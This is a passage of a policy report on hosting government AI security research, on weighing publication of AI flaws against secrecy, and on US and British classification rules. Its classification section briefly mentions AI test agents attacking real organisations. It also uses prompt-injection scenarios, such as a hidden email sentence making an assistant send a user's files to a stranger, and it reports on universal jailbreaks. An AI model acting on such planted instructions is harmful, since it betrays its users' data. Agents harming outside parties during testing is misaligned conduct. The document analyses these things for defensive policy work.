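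The bill would authorise $20 million a year. It would let the Commerce Secretary appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the usual civil service rules and pay them as much as the US vice president earns. Fifteen is a small number, but the clause addresses a hiring problem for any government host, because AI companies want the same experts and can pay them far more. The whole section would expire five years after becoming law.

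Companies could sign voluntary agreements to have the centre test their systems, and the tests could be "classified or unclassified", as appropriate. The director would have to consult members of the intelligence community, along with the defence, energy and homeland security departments. These consultations would bring in threat intelligence without moving the centre into a spy agency, but some of the civilian centre's work would take place in secret.

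Under a clause headed "Optional publication", the director "may" publish assessments of American and foreign systems, or of security flaws, but would not have to. Anything the centre did publish would go through NIST's own review process as far as practicable. Results would therefore normally be released through a scientific institution, which is an advantage over the NSA, even though neither centre would have a firm duty to publish its research.

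The bill would give strong protection to information that companies provide to the centre. The public could not obtain it through disclosure law, the centre could not release it without the company's consent, and no American government body could use it to regulate the company's related activities. These protections should make companies more willing to take part. But the bill does not make clear whether the centre's test results count as information the company provided. If testers found a serious weakness in an unreleased model, the company that lent it might argue that they do, and refuse to let the centre release the finding. Congress could prevent this argument by stating that the centre owns its test results, while the company keeps control of its model, code and documents.

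The bill also allows, but does not require, the Commerce Secretary to study whether to move the centre to another agency of the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency there. The options do not include moving it to an intelligence agency. Two congressional committees would have to receive any such study within 30 days.

Even a move within the Commerce Department could change how companies behave, because the department also contains the bureau that enforces export controls. A company might show a weakness to scientists at NIST but hesitate if those scientists worked beside officials who could restrict its sales, even though the bill bans using the information for regulation. An independent agency would avoid this problem, but it would be small and new and would have to build the administrative support and scientific reputation that NIST already provides.

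### Partners abroad

The two British bodies have different foreign partners. According to Civil Service World's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research*, LASR planned to work first with NATO allies and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. AISI has mostly made agreements with other research bodies and civilian institutes.

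In 2024, AISI announced a partnership with Inria, the French national institute for research in digital science. Inria's scientists routinely publish their work, so the two sides could share a good deal without first creating a secret channel. In May 2026, AISI and the Australian AI Safety Institute agreed to share research findings and work together on testing methods.

Canada assigns secret work to its signals intelligence agency, the CSE, and open work to its AI Safety Institute, which became AISI's partner in 2024. A Canadian finding about model behaviour can therefore reach Britain through the two civilian institutes, while a report based on intercepted messages can go from the CSE to GCHQ. This division works less well when a problem involves both kinds of work, such as when an intercepted message reveals a new way to manipulate a model.

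A US centre under the House bill could also share information and exchange staff with similar bodies abroad, except in countries that American law treats as foreign adversaries. A civilian body can arrange such exchanges much more easily, because visiting scientists do not need permission to enter an intelligence agency.

### What each host gives up

A spy agency's main advantage is that it knows what real attackers are doing. In *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, Jarvis (2026) told companies that the British government had "sovereign classified intelligence" that they could not replicate. Jarvis was asking them to work with the government and had good reason to stress what it could offer, but the point is sound. If GCHQ learns that a foreign service is planting instructions in a certain kind of document, its researchers can test that attack the same day. An outside team without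 that intelligence may spend months on a threat that nobody is using.

The agency loses researchers who cannot get a clearance, do not want one or need to publish to advance their careers. By contrast, AISI, a civilian body, had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford and 23 other researchers within about three months of its founding, and by May 2024 its technical team had more than 30 people. Outsiders also have doubts about how an agency will use their findings. AI companies still work with the NSA, but a large company can negotiate terms more easily than a doctoral student, who usually cannot negotiate at all.

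Staff at a civilian institute can test models thoroughly and still choose the wrong tests because they have not seen the relevant intelligence. Giving some of them security clearances helps, but if a NIST scientist, for example, has to classify a test because it draws on a classified report, colleagues without clearances cannot check or repeat it. The institute can reduce this problem by asking intelligence agencies for general descriptions of threats that uncleared staff may read, and by keeping classified tests separate from those it intends to publish.

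Partnerships are good at training people and drawing on many fields. No single institution is likely to have all the experts in mathematics, physics, engineering and business that LASR can reach. But a partnership can be bound by the restrictions of its most secretive member without having an agency's clear chain of command. The founding agreement could partly solve this by naming one official who decides on release, setting a time limit and letting the university publish if the official does not answer.

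A civilian institute seems the best main host for most AI security research. Much of the work concerns commercial products and methods that other scientists need to check, and AISI has shown that a government body can publish a great deal while withholding some findings. Research that starts from an intercept or an informant belongs in the spy agency, which has to protect the source anyway. University partnerships suit longer projects and doctoral training, provided students know the publication rules before they start.

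A government that uses several hosts must make sure they coordinate. The American proposals would require this in only one direction. The House bill would require the director of the NIST centre to consult the intelligence agencies, but the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2026 bill dropped the earlier proposal that the NSA centre coordinate with NIST. If both passed as written, the NSA centre could run its own test-bed without telling the NIST centre what it had found.

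## Estimating whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

Whichever institution hosts the research, its staff must judge whether publishing each finding would help attackers or defenders more. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, Peter Swire (2004), an American law professor who had worked on computer security at the White House, argued that the slogans people tend to rely on for this judgement are often wrong. Computer scientists say there is "no security through obscurity", while soldiers say "loose lips sink ships". Swire wanted to know when each slogan holds.

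### Kerckhoffs's principle

The computer scientists' slogan goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris. His 1883 *La cryptographie militaire* listed six requirements for an army's cipher. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The users would still share a secret key, which they could change whenever they liked, but everything else, including the code tables, dictionaries and machines, had to be safe to lose.

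Kerckhoffs reasoned that a few people exchanging letters for a short time can rely on almost any ingenious trick, but an army has to give its system to many officers for years, and the enemy may capture a copy in any engagement. He mentioned a Spaniard who stole the cipher of Suchet, one of Napoleon's commanders, and used it to help his countrymen retake two towns. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, draws the broader lesson that each secret in any security system is a possible point of failure, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace.

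Kerckhoffs's principle is a guide for designers and does not settle whether someone who has just found a flaw should publish it. AI systems also often fall short of the principle. An army that loses its key can issue a new one, but there is no key to change when a language model obeys instructions hidden in a calendar entry, and its users stay exposed until engineers alter the model or the software around it. Model weights are also a bad secret by this standard, because a company that loses them can replace them only by training another model.

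### Swire's model

Swire (2004), in *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, described his project as asking how far Kerckhoffs's assumption applies outside cryptography. His model has two variables. One is how much disclosure would help attackers, by pointing out a weakness they would otherwise have missed. The other is how much it would help defenders, by teaching them to fix the weakness and alerting more of them to it. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* gives his names for the four combinations:

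| | Defenders gain little | Defenders gain much |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers gain little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Attackers gain much** | Military | Information sharing |

The position of a minefield is a military case, because disclosing it would help the enemy walk round the mines, while outsiders could do little to improve the minefield. A warning about an ongoing data-poisoning campaign would be an information-sharing case, because AI companies need the warning but it could also give other attackers the idea.

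Swire thought computer security often differs from military security because attackers can try again. A hidden trap works best on the first person to reach it. Hackers can easily probe a firewall or a popular program over and over, learn something each time and tell one another, so a secret weakness does not stay secret for long. A public chatbot is an extreme example, because anyone can send it thousands of prompts. Secrecy better protects a model that runs only on a classified network, because an adversary may get very few attempts at it. A commercial model that the military also uses is harder to judge, since attackers can practise on the public version.

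Swire posted his paper to a mailing list of security specialists. Barry Fitzgerald, one of the more careful critics, replied that Swire had exaggerated the conflict, because advocates of openness mostly want disclosure about software distributed to them, not missile plans. This objection is useful to an AI security centre because much of what the centre studies is on public sale.

Swire rated each effect only as high or low, which led *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) to call the model "semi-mathematical". These ratings are enough to sort the easy cases, but when attackers and defenders both stand to gain a lot, someone has to estimate how much each would gain.

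### Why AI findings may be different

In 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of its largest GPT-2 language models, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University then copied and published a version of GPT-2 to show that the delay was futile. One of them also cited computer security, where researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned that both sides were relying on an analogy with computer security that might not fit AI.

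Disclosure suits software because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it over the internet. Flaws in locks can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems in buildings around the world, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

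Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI misuse is often more like the locks example. Criminals had already used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive by phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and which nobody can patch. Software that detects fake voices would help only if someone ran it on ordinary calls, which might require surveillance and would raise false alarms. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector.

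The effect of a paper also depends on who reads it. Shevlane and Dafoe described a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it themselves. A leading foreign laboratory may learn little, and a vandal may not understand the paper. A new insight is most useful to strong teams, working code to weaker ones, and trained weights to people who cannot afford to train a model. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They left out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public accountability, so their conclusion is not a complete case for secrecy.

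Shevlane and Dafoe's argument is also mainly about people using AI against society. When someone attacks an AI system, the target is software, which engineers can sometimes patch. For example, a company could make an assistant ask its user before it opens a window, but the deeper weakness behind prompt injection would remain, and that is much harder to remove. Shevlane and Dafoe's checklist includes the right question for such cases, whether a superficial change would be enough.

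They thought researchers should ignore the chance that someone else will soon publish the same result, and should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This advice suits a profession better than a government centre, which cannot set a rule for foreign laboratories. When a centre considers a single flaw, the chance that others will publish it is part of the chance that attackers will learn of it.

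### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 organisations use an AI product and a centre discovers a flaw in it. Let p be the chance that attackers find the flaw within a year if the centre keeps it secret, and let f be the share of organisations that fix it once the centre publishes. Assume that publication informs every attacker and that no organisation fixes the flaw while it is secret.

If the centre keeps the flaw secret, the expected number of exposed organisations is 1,000 × p. If it publishes, the expected number is 1,000 × (1 − f). Publishing is therefore better when 1 − f is smaller than p. With p = 0.2, more than 80% of organisations would have to fix the flaw to justify publishing. With p = 0.6, more than 40% would have to. If half of them fix it, the centre should keep the flaw secret when p = 0.2 and publish when p = 0.6.

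The answer changes if the centre warns the manufacturer privately and publishes three months later, by which time 90% of organisations have installed a fix. If attackers are equally likely to succeed at any time of year, their chance of finding the flaw in those three months is roughly 5% when p = 0.2 and 20% when p = 0.6. If, pessimistically, an early discovery exposes all 1,000 organisations, the expected number exposed is 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 100 = 145 in the first case and 280 in the second.

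| Organisations exposed, on average | p = 0.2 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the flaw secret | 200 | 600 |
| Publish at once (f = 0.5) | 500 | 500 |
| Warn the manufacturer, then publish | 145 | 280 |

On these figures, fixing the product and never explaining why would be better still, exposing only 65 organisations when p = 0.2. That may be possible for a service that a company runs on its own servers. It is harder when customers install the fix themselves, because attackers can work out from the patch what it repairs. Customers may also ignore an update if nobody tells them why it matters.

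Choi, Fershtman and Gandal (2005) derived the same rule from a fuller economic model in *Internet Security, Vulnerability Disclosure, and Software Provision*. In their model, a software company will announce a flaw only if attackers' chance of finding it on their own is at least as high as the share of customers who would leave it unpatched. The threshold that is best for society is lower, because the company cares most about the customer who is only just willing to buy and will not bother with patches, while the average customer values security more. A centre should therefore not leave the decision entirely to the manufacturer. But the model does not support compulsory publication either, since announcing a flaw that attackers are unlikely to find can do more harm than good.

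Choi and colleagues also showed why f rarely reaches 1 when patching is voluntary and takes effort. If everyone else patched, attackers would have little reason to attack, so each customer would be tempted to skip the work. The Slammer worm of January 2003 infected 90% of unprotected computers within ten minutes, even though the flaw it used had been disclosed six months earlier and a patch was available.

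Several assumptions carry the result of the example:

- Every attacker can use the published finding. If only some can, publishing is safer than the formula suggests.
- Nobody can fix anything under secrecy. A centre that can quietly protect government networks has a stronger case for waiting.
- Each exposed organisation suffers the same loss. A spy service that finds a flaw may use it on three ministries, while criminals who read about it may attack every hospital they can reach.
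- The finding concerns one flaw. A paper may also teach attackers a method that works elsewhere, or help defenders prevent a whole class of flaws.

The estimate of p is the weakest part. Researchers have measured how often people independently find the same flaw in ordinary software, but those rates may not apply to language models.

The length of a private warning can also mislead. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, modelled a related decision, in which a developer gives a powerful model to selected defenders before releasing it to everyone. The head start works only if the defenders put the model to use before adversaries obtain a substitute and before the public release. If defenders do so at a rate of μ a year, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of λ, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is

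μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months. A one-year head start then succeeds about 11% of the time, and an unlimited one would do almost no better. If defenders are slow, their speed may matter more than the choice between 45 and 90 days that officials argue over.

A publication deadline can make manufacturers write patches faster. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* treats the protected period before publication as a way to influence how quickly a manufacturer writes a patch and how good the patch is. When Choi and colleagues wrote, the American coordination centre CERT/CC gave manufacturers 45 days and then published the vulnerability whether or not a patch was ready.

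### Three kinds of AI finding

A flaw in one product is the easiest case. The centre knows whom to warn, and a company that runs the product on its own servers can repair it for every customer at once. Since f is then close to 1, the centre should normally warn the company and publish after the repair, even if attackers were unlikely to find the flaw.

A weakness shared by many models is much harder to handle. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. It found that organisations that receive a report do not pass it on by default, so a researcher whose finding affects five developers may have to file five reports. The reporting forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Longpre and colleagues built a system that can send one report to several developers and coordinators, which should shorten the private stage. However, each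 extra recipient could leak the report, and nobody can repair all the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

If a weakness shared by many models has no fix and attackers are unlikely to find it, the estimate favours secrecy. But the chance that attackers find it is unlikely to stay low, because they can discover it in any of those models. A centre can often disclose that the weakness exists and how serious it is without publishing a working attack. Developers then know what to look for, and less skilled attackers do not get a ready-made tool.

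A measurement of what a model can do may give defenders nothing to patch, but it helps them prepare earlier. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* said that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. A hospital could use that figure to justify faster repairs, while a criminal could learn much the same by trying the models. It is usually right to publish broad results about models already on sale. The centre should be more careful with an unreleased model, since foreign spies could learn from a striking result which weights are worth stealing.

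Some researchers already publish measurements while withholding tools. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports how people can influence the sources that AI search engines cite. The researchers published their measurements because manipulators could already buy the know-how, but said they would not release the templates they used to generate content.

### Has open scrutiny improved AI defences?

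Good recent evidence shows that outsiders find weaknesses developers missed, but the evidence that publication leads developers to fix them is weaker. AISI has found universal jailbreaks, which override a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it has tested. But its experts took 40 times as long to find one for biological misuse in one leading model as in another released six months earlier.

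That is a large improvement, but much of AISI's work with developers happens in private, so the improvement supports letting outsiders test a model more than it supports publishing everything they find. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, attributes the gains mainly to developers' effort and investment. Some companies' models resisted the testers for about five hours and others for about 30 minutes. The talk reports much less progress where attackers can change a model's weights.

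Publication has a clearer benefit when it exposes false confidence. Published defences have often failed when outsiders tested them, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) urges developers to release defences in forms that others can easily examine. Sometimes the test itself is at fault. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a defence that produced a significant benefit in three of four test conditions or in none, depending only on the text in one internal slot. A stronger attack would not have revealed this problem. Someone had to examine how the researchers scored the defence, and outsiders cannot do that if a centre classifies its evaluation methods.

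AISI's October 2026 study of open-weight protein models is a good example of a useful warning. AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data was effective, but the safeguard might not survive further training. A developer who read only the first half of that finding could release a model with too much confidence.

Publishing a paper does not guarantee that anyone will check it. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its main claim. This was a small pilot in which one person classified the papers, but the result is still discouraging. A centre that wants its published work checked may have to pay someone to do it.

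The best evidence against immediate publication comes from ordinary software. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares flaws disclosed to everyone with flaws disclosed first to a limited group. Using 2.4 billion security alerts from 960 firms, the researchers found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets. In a summary for the London School of Economics, they report that the total number of attacks was about the same. Attacks on fully disclosed flaws started sooner and ended sooner. An early start would be especially harmful for AI systems that take months to repair, so this result supports private warnings more than permanent secrecy.

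Researchers who publish attacks do not reliably supply defences. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) covers 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. In 57% of them the researchers recognised that others could misuse the work, but only 15% reported countermeasures. Supporters of publication usually argue that it helps people protect themselves, but readers of most of these papers would have to work out the countermeasures on their own.

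### Releasing part of a finding

Most of these problems look easier if a centre can publish part of a finding and restrict the rest. It could release the general result to everyone, send technical details to affected developers, and let vetted researchers examine the working attack. Biologists have faced the same choice when asked to remove passages from papers on dangerous viruses.

Navaie proposes a four-level scale of disclosure and a procedure for deciding disputes about dangerous information. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that trusted institutions could access sensitive AI research through monitored online services, with identity checks and detailed records of use. This would let more people work on a problem without giving them their own copy of the research, but it would exclude capable researchers without a recognised institutional affiliation.

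Commey's model covers four ways to release a powerful model: controlled access, a head start for defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards came out best in 44%, the head start in 31% and controlled access in 18%. When Commey varied the assumptions more widely, controlled access rose to 32%, almost level with safeguarded release at 33%. These percentages mostly show how much the answer depends on quantities that nobody has yet measured well, not the odds that a policy is right.

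Partial release may also protect less than it used to. Leaving out the code once stopped people who could not write it themselves, but an AI coding agent may be able to rebuild a tool from a paper's description. AISI thought this possibility serious enough to test. Before withholding code, a centre should check whether a current agent can reproduce the attack from the planned text.

A centre should also record its estimates of p and f each time it decides whether to publish. After a few years it could count how many of its withheld flaws other people had found, and how many users had fixed the published ones. It could then correct its estimates, and an overseer with access to the records could see whether the centre had been too secretive or too open.

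## Deciding what may be classified

A centre may have no power to classify a finding, even if it concludes that publication would mostly help attackers. American officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, and most research on AI security takes place in companies and universities. Whether an attack is classified therefore depends heavily on who found it and who paid for the work.

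### The four conditions

The main rules are in President Obama's Executive Order 13526. They were still in force in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-05* (2026) set out how to appeal under them. The office, part of the National Archives, oversees the classification system for the president. Any president could replace the order without asking Congress, and the Senate Intelligence Committee allowed for this in its 2026 bill by referring to the order "or any successor order".

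Under the Obama administration's order, an official may classify new information only when four conditions hold:

- The official has the authority to make original classification decisions.
- The government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government.
- The information belongs to one of eight listed categories.
- The official determines that a leak could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

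In fiscal 2024, agencies reported only 1,661 officials who could make the initial decision to classify information, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). Everyone else with a clearance can only apply decisions that one of these officials has already made.

The fourth condition should rule out vague fears such as "this could help our enemies", because the official must be able to describe the damage. An adequate description would be "a foreign service could use this prompt to read the files of three departments until the manufacturer repairs the product". However, the official does not have to write this description down, since the document needs only a concise reason that cites the category. A centre that wanted better decisions could require its officials to write it down.

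Officials must leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about whether it needs classifying, and they must choose the lower level if they doubt the level. Under the order, the first rule creates no rights subject to judicial review, so nobody can go to court to enforce it.

The order also bans classification for certain purposes, including hiding violations of the law, preventing embarrassment and restraining competition. A centre whose test agents had attacked real organisations, as AISI's did, could not classify the incident merely because it was embarrassing. It might still be able to classify the details of how it tests models.

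Another ban covers "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". This protects less AI security research than it seems to. A mathematical result about why language models confuse instructions with data would probably qualify as basic research. But a working attack on a commercial assistant is applied research, and it clearly relates to national security if the armed forces use the assistant. The requirement that the government own or control the information protects most outside researchers better.

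Officials must also choose a date or event to end the secrecy. If they cannot settle on an earlier date, the usual period is ten years, which they can extend to 25. Ten years is far too long for most flaws in AI products, because the products may no longer exist by then. A better choice would be an event, such as the manufacturer finishing the repair.

All this applies to civilian bodies too. The implementing rules (reproduced in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations) bind any part of the executive branch that comes to possess classified information. The scientists at the NIST centre would have to follow them as strictly as the NSA does.

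### The 1985 directive on fundamental research

A second document deals with research that the government funds at universities and laboratories. In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was using open science to improve its weapons. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a 1982 study by the National Academy of Sciences, chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Corson's panel found that a significant amount of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but little of it through universities or open scientific communication.

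The Reagan administration drew on that finding in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied work in science and engineering whose results researchers normally publish and share widely. This excludes proprietary research and industrial work such as product design, whose results usually stay private. Because the definition includes applied research, it covers much more AI security work than the executive order's ban.

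Under the policy, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the agency must use classification. It must consider whether classification is needed before it awards a grant or contract, and review its awards periodically afterwards. An agency may not restrict the conduct or reporting of unclassified fundamental research that the government funds, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

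The early decision helps a university because a professor who learns before signing that the results will be classified can decline the money, or at least avoid assigning the project to a doctoral student who needs to publish. The periodic reviews weaken this protection, since an agency could decide halfway through that the work had become too sensitive to publish.

Scientists had argued with the government over such controls since a Defense Science Board report in 1976. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, in the physicists' magazine Physics Today, welcomed the directive as a milestone. Within months, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* (1986), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that the exception for statutes was a loophole. A memorandum sent to cabinet officers with the directive drew attention to the powers under those statutes and did not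 mention any need to preserve openness.

NSDD-189 appears to still be in force in 2026, although the evidence is less direct than for the executive order. The Defense Department reaffirmed it in a memorandum on contracted research, which the Association of American Universities reproduces in *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. Stanford's research policies still included *National Security Decision Directive 189* in May 2026. But a university's policy page is weak evidence of how firmly the current White House would defend a 41-year-old directive, which a president can withdraw at any time.

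The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) says that efforts to protect sensitive science must respect Americans' liberties and not unduly slow innovation. The news site ExecutiveGov reports that the strategy would reduce over-classification that keeps people out of national security work, but deny fundamental research funding to entities the government considers high-risk.

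The Pentagon has already used funding in this way. Peck (2026) reported in October, in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*, that it had ordered 30 universities to review their ties with foreign institutions or risk losing federal money, and that some had cut those ties. A professor who loses a foreign co-author may be unable to finish a paper, even though the order did not classify any, and NSDD-189 covers the conduct of research as well as its reporting. The Pentagon could reply that it is choosing whom to fund, which the directive leaves it free to do.

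### Three ways round the rule

Agencies can restrict research without classifying it, for example by marking material as controlled unclassified information (CUI). If the NSA gives a university team a log of attacks on a government chatbot and marks it as CUI, the team cannot publish a paper that reproduces the protected details. The restriction applies as soon as the team receives the log, so researchers need to ask about markings before they accept data.

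An agency can base a controlled unclassified information (CUI) marking on a regulation or a government-wide policy, but NSDD-189 allows restrictions on unclassified fundamental research only where a statute provides for them. If an agency used CUI to restrict the results of such research without a statute, the university would have a good argument that the agency was breaking the president's policy. The university might still choose to comply rather than argue with its sponsor.

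The rules also vary between agencies. At the end of fiscal 2024, only half of the 82 departments and agencies that the Information Security Oversight Office tracked had completed their CUI policies. The Defense and Commerce departments had finished, but the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the spy agencies, did not expect to finish until the end of 2029.

Export controls are a second way, and they rest on statutes, so they fall within the directive's exception. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. A professor might need a government licence before explaining a controlled method to a foreign doctoral student. The rules generally exempt fundamental research that the team is free to publish. But a university can lose the exemption by giving a sponsor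 the right to approve its papers, and this can limit which students may join the project.

Congress can also change what is controlled. COGR, an association of research universities, explained in 2001 that Congress had moved all satellites, including research satellites and their data, from the Commerce Department's export rules to the State Department's stricter ones. NSDD-189 remained in place, but it gave university space scientists little protection against a new statute. AI researchers would be in the same position if Congress put certain attacks or evaluation methods under export control.

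The third way affects patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order an applicant not to disclose an invention and can block the patent. The Federation of American Scientists, which tracks government secrecy, has pointed out that this power covers private inventions the government neither owns nor controls. It is therefore broader than the power to classify. The NSA used it against cryptographers in the 1970s.

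A patent office notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes three types of secrecy order. One prevents unlawful exports of technical data, one requires the applicant to treat classified data like any other classified material, and a general order covers the remaining cases. Each lasts a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly.

The patent office's figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show a sharp recent increase:

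| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders withdrawn | Total in force at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 |

A more recent talk on patents, *Your patent sucks*, gives a total of 6,543 and counts 18 orders on private inventors in fiscal 2025.

The Navy and Air Force sponsored most of the new orders in 2024, and the NSA sponsored only two. Nobody outside government can tell how many orders concern AI, because officials have not released the criteria they use, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The power to issue these orders probably matters little to academics who study attacks, since they seldom patent them. It matters more to a start-up that needs to patent a defence to attract investors.

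### One attack, three discoverers

Suppose that a certain sentence, hidden in an email, makes a popular AI assistant send its user's files to a stranger, and that several government departments use the assistant.

An NSA employee discovers the sentence at work. The government has produced the information, which could fall under the category for vulnerabilities of systems relating to national security. If the agency wants to use the attack for spying, the category for intelligence methods may also apply. The employee probably has no authority to make an original decision, so consults a classification guide, a document in which an authorised official has recorded what to classify and at what level. If the guide covers flaws in commercial AI products, the employee applies the marking it gives. If it does not, the employee must protect the finding and send it to an agency with the right authority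 and expertise, which has 30 days to decide.

If an engineer at a contractor discovers the sentence while testing the assistant for the NSA, the outcome is much the same, because the company produced the information for the government and the 30-day procedure also covers contractors. If the engineer instead discovers it while working on a bank's project, the NSA has no obvious claim to the information and cannot classify it merely because the company also holds a government contract.

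The difficult case is an engineer who works on both projects. If the NSA has classified the sentence and the engineer "discovers" it again for the bank a month later, the company will struggle to show that the second discovery was independent of the first. Putting different people on the two projects would be safer.

A university team could make the same discovery with an ordinary federal grant, whose sponsor decided before the award that the work did not need to be classified. Under NSDD-189, the team should be free to publish. The team would be wise to warn the manufacturer first as a matter of responsible conduct, but that does not give the sponsor a veto over publication.

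The executive order's 30-day procedure also covers grant recipients, who must protect any finding they believe requires classification and send it to the appropriate agency. Because the duty depends on the researcher's belief, a cautious professor could start a process that a less cautious one would not consider. To classify the result, the agency would still need to show that the government owned or controlled it, or that the team had produced it for the government. Paying for open research is a weak basis for that claim, especially when the sponsor has already treated the project as unclassified.

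If all three make the discovery in the same month, the university team may present the attack at a conference while the NSA's report on it stays secret. The order requires officials to declassify information once it no longer meets the standard for secrecy, but the report stays classified until an official makes that decision. In the meantime, the NSA employee might know that the team's proposed fix does not work and be unable to tell them.

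### Where the decision goes wrong

The most avoidable mistake is to classify a flaw because its source is secret. If the NSA learned of the sentence from an intercepted message, it has good reason to protect the message, but it may still be able to warn the manufacturer about the sentence without revealing how it learned of it. When classified material makes up only a small part of a document, the order tells officials to put it in a separate addendum whenever practicable, though an analyst in a hurry will find it easier to mark the whole report Secret.

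Poor classification guides make this worse. In fiscal 2024 the Information Security Oversight Office examined nine guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and found deficiencies in eight. Two did not give the classification level for each piece of information, and three lacked specific reasons or left too much of the decision to the reader. Another agency's guide complied with the rules, but none of the employees inspectors interviewed used it or knew it existed.

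An AI security centre could avoid some of these problems by writing a classification guide before its research starts. The guide could leave general results about commercial models unclassified, protect intelligence sources, and allow a working attack to be kept secret only until the manufacturer has fixed the flaw. An unclassified version would let a university see what could be classified before it agreed to take part.

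Harmless facts can also become sensitive when combined. A public contract might show that a department has bought a certain AI assistant, a conference paper might describe an attack on that assistant, and a job advertisement might reveal that the department still runs an old version. Together, these facts could help an attacker decide where to start. The order lets officials classify such a compilation if it reveals a connection that meets the usual standard for classification and does not appear in the separate items.

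This rule is reasonable, but officials could easily stretch it, since almost any fact might be useful to an enemy who already has the others. A centre should therefore require the official to name the connection that the compilation reveals. The centre should also consider who else could make that connection. Classifying its list leaves the three documents public, and a foreign service can use an AI agent to search for them. The department might be safer if the centre simply told it to update its software.

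### British rules

Britain classifies information as Official, Secret or Top Secret under a government policy. Staff can mark Official material "Sensitive" if it needs more care, which is roughly comparable to the US category of Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI). The Patents Act 1977 lets the patent office stop a patent application from being published if publication could harm national security.

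British export controls exempt basic scientific research, but define it as work that is not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim. A study of how to break one commercial model might not qualify for the exemption. Even then, it would need a licence only if it involved controlled technology, which most AI research probably does not. Britain does not appear to have a close equivalent of NSDD-189, so a doctoral student at LASR depends more on the terms of the funding agreement.

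### How much is over-classified?

People who run the American system have complained for decades that officials classify too much. In 1997 a commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan reported that officials had created about 400,000 new secrets at the Top Secret level in 1995. The commission wanted Congress to put the principles of classification into a statute, but they still rest mainly on a presidential order. In 2018 the oversight office called the system unsustainable and said old practices and outdated technology were holding it back, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018).

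More recently, officials have reached similar conclusions. In August 2025 the oversight office's director wrote to President Trump about "longstanding systemic issues of overclassification". The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress, made over-classification a priority in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026). A reform effort the White House began in 2022 had produced no new policies by the end of fiscal 2024.

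It is much harder to establish how much of the secret material should be public. The Moynihan figure shows there were a great many secrets, but some were surely necessary. The oversight office found errors or discrepancies in 34% of the 161 classified documents it inspected in fiscal 2024, but the most common fault was a missing list of sources, which does not mean the document was wrongly classified.

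Congress tried to get better evidence through the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010, which the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* discusses. The act required inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of government departments, to examine how their departments classified information. In 2013, the Justice Department's inspector general reported finding no sign of widespread misclassification, but found that officials persistently misunderstood parts of the process. This is some evidence against the most sweeping complaints, at least for one department.

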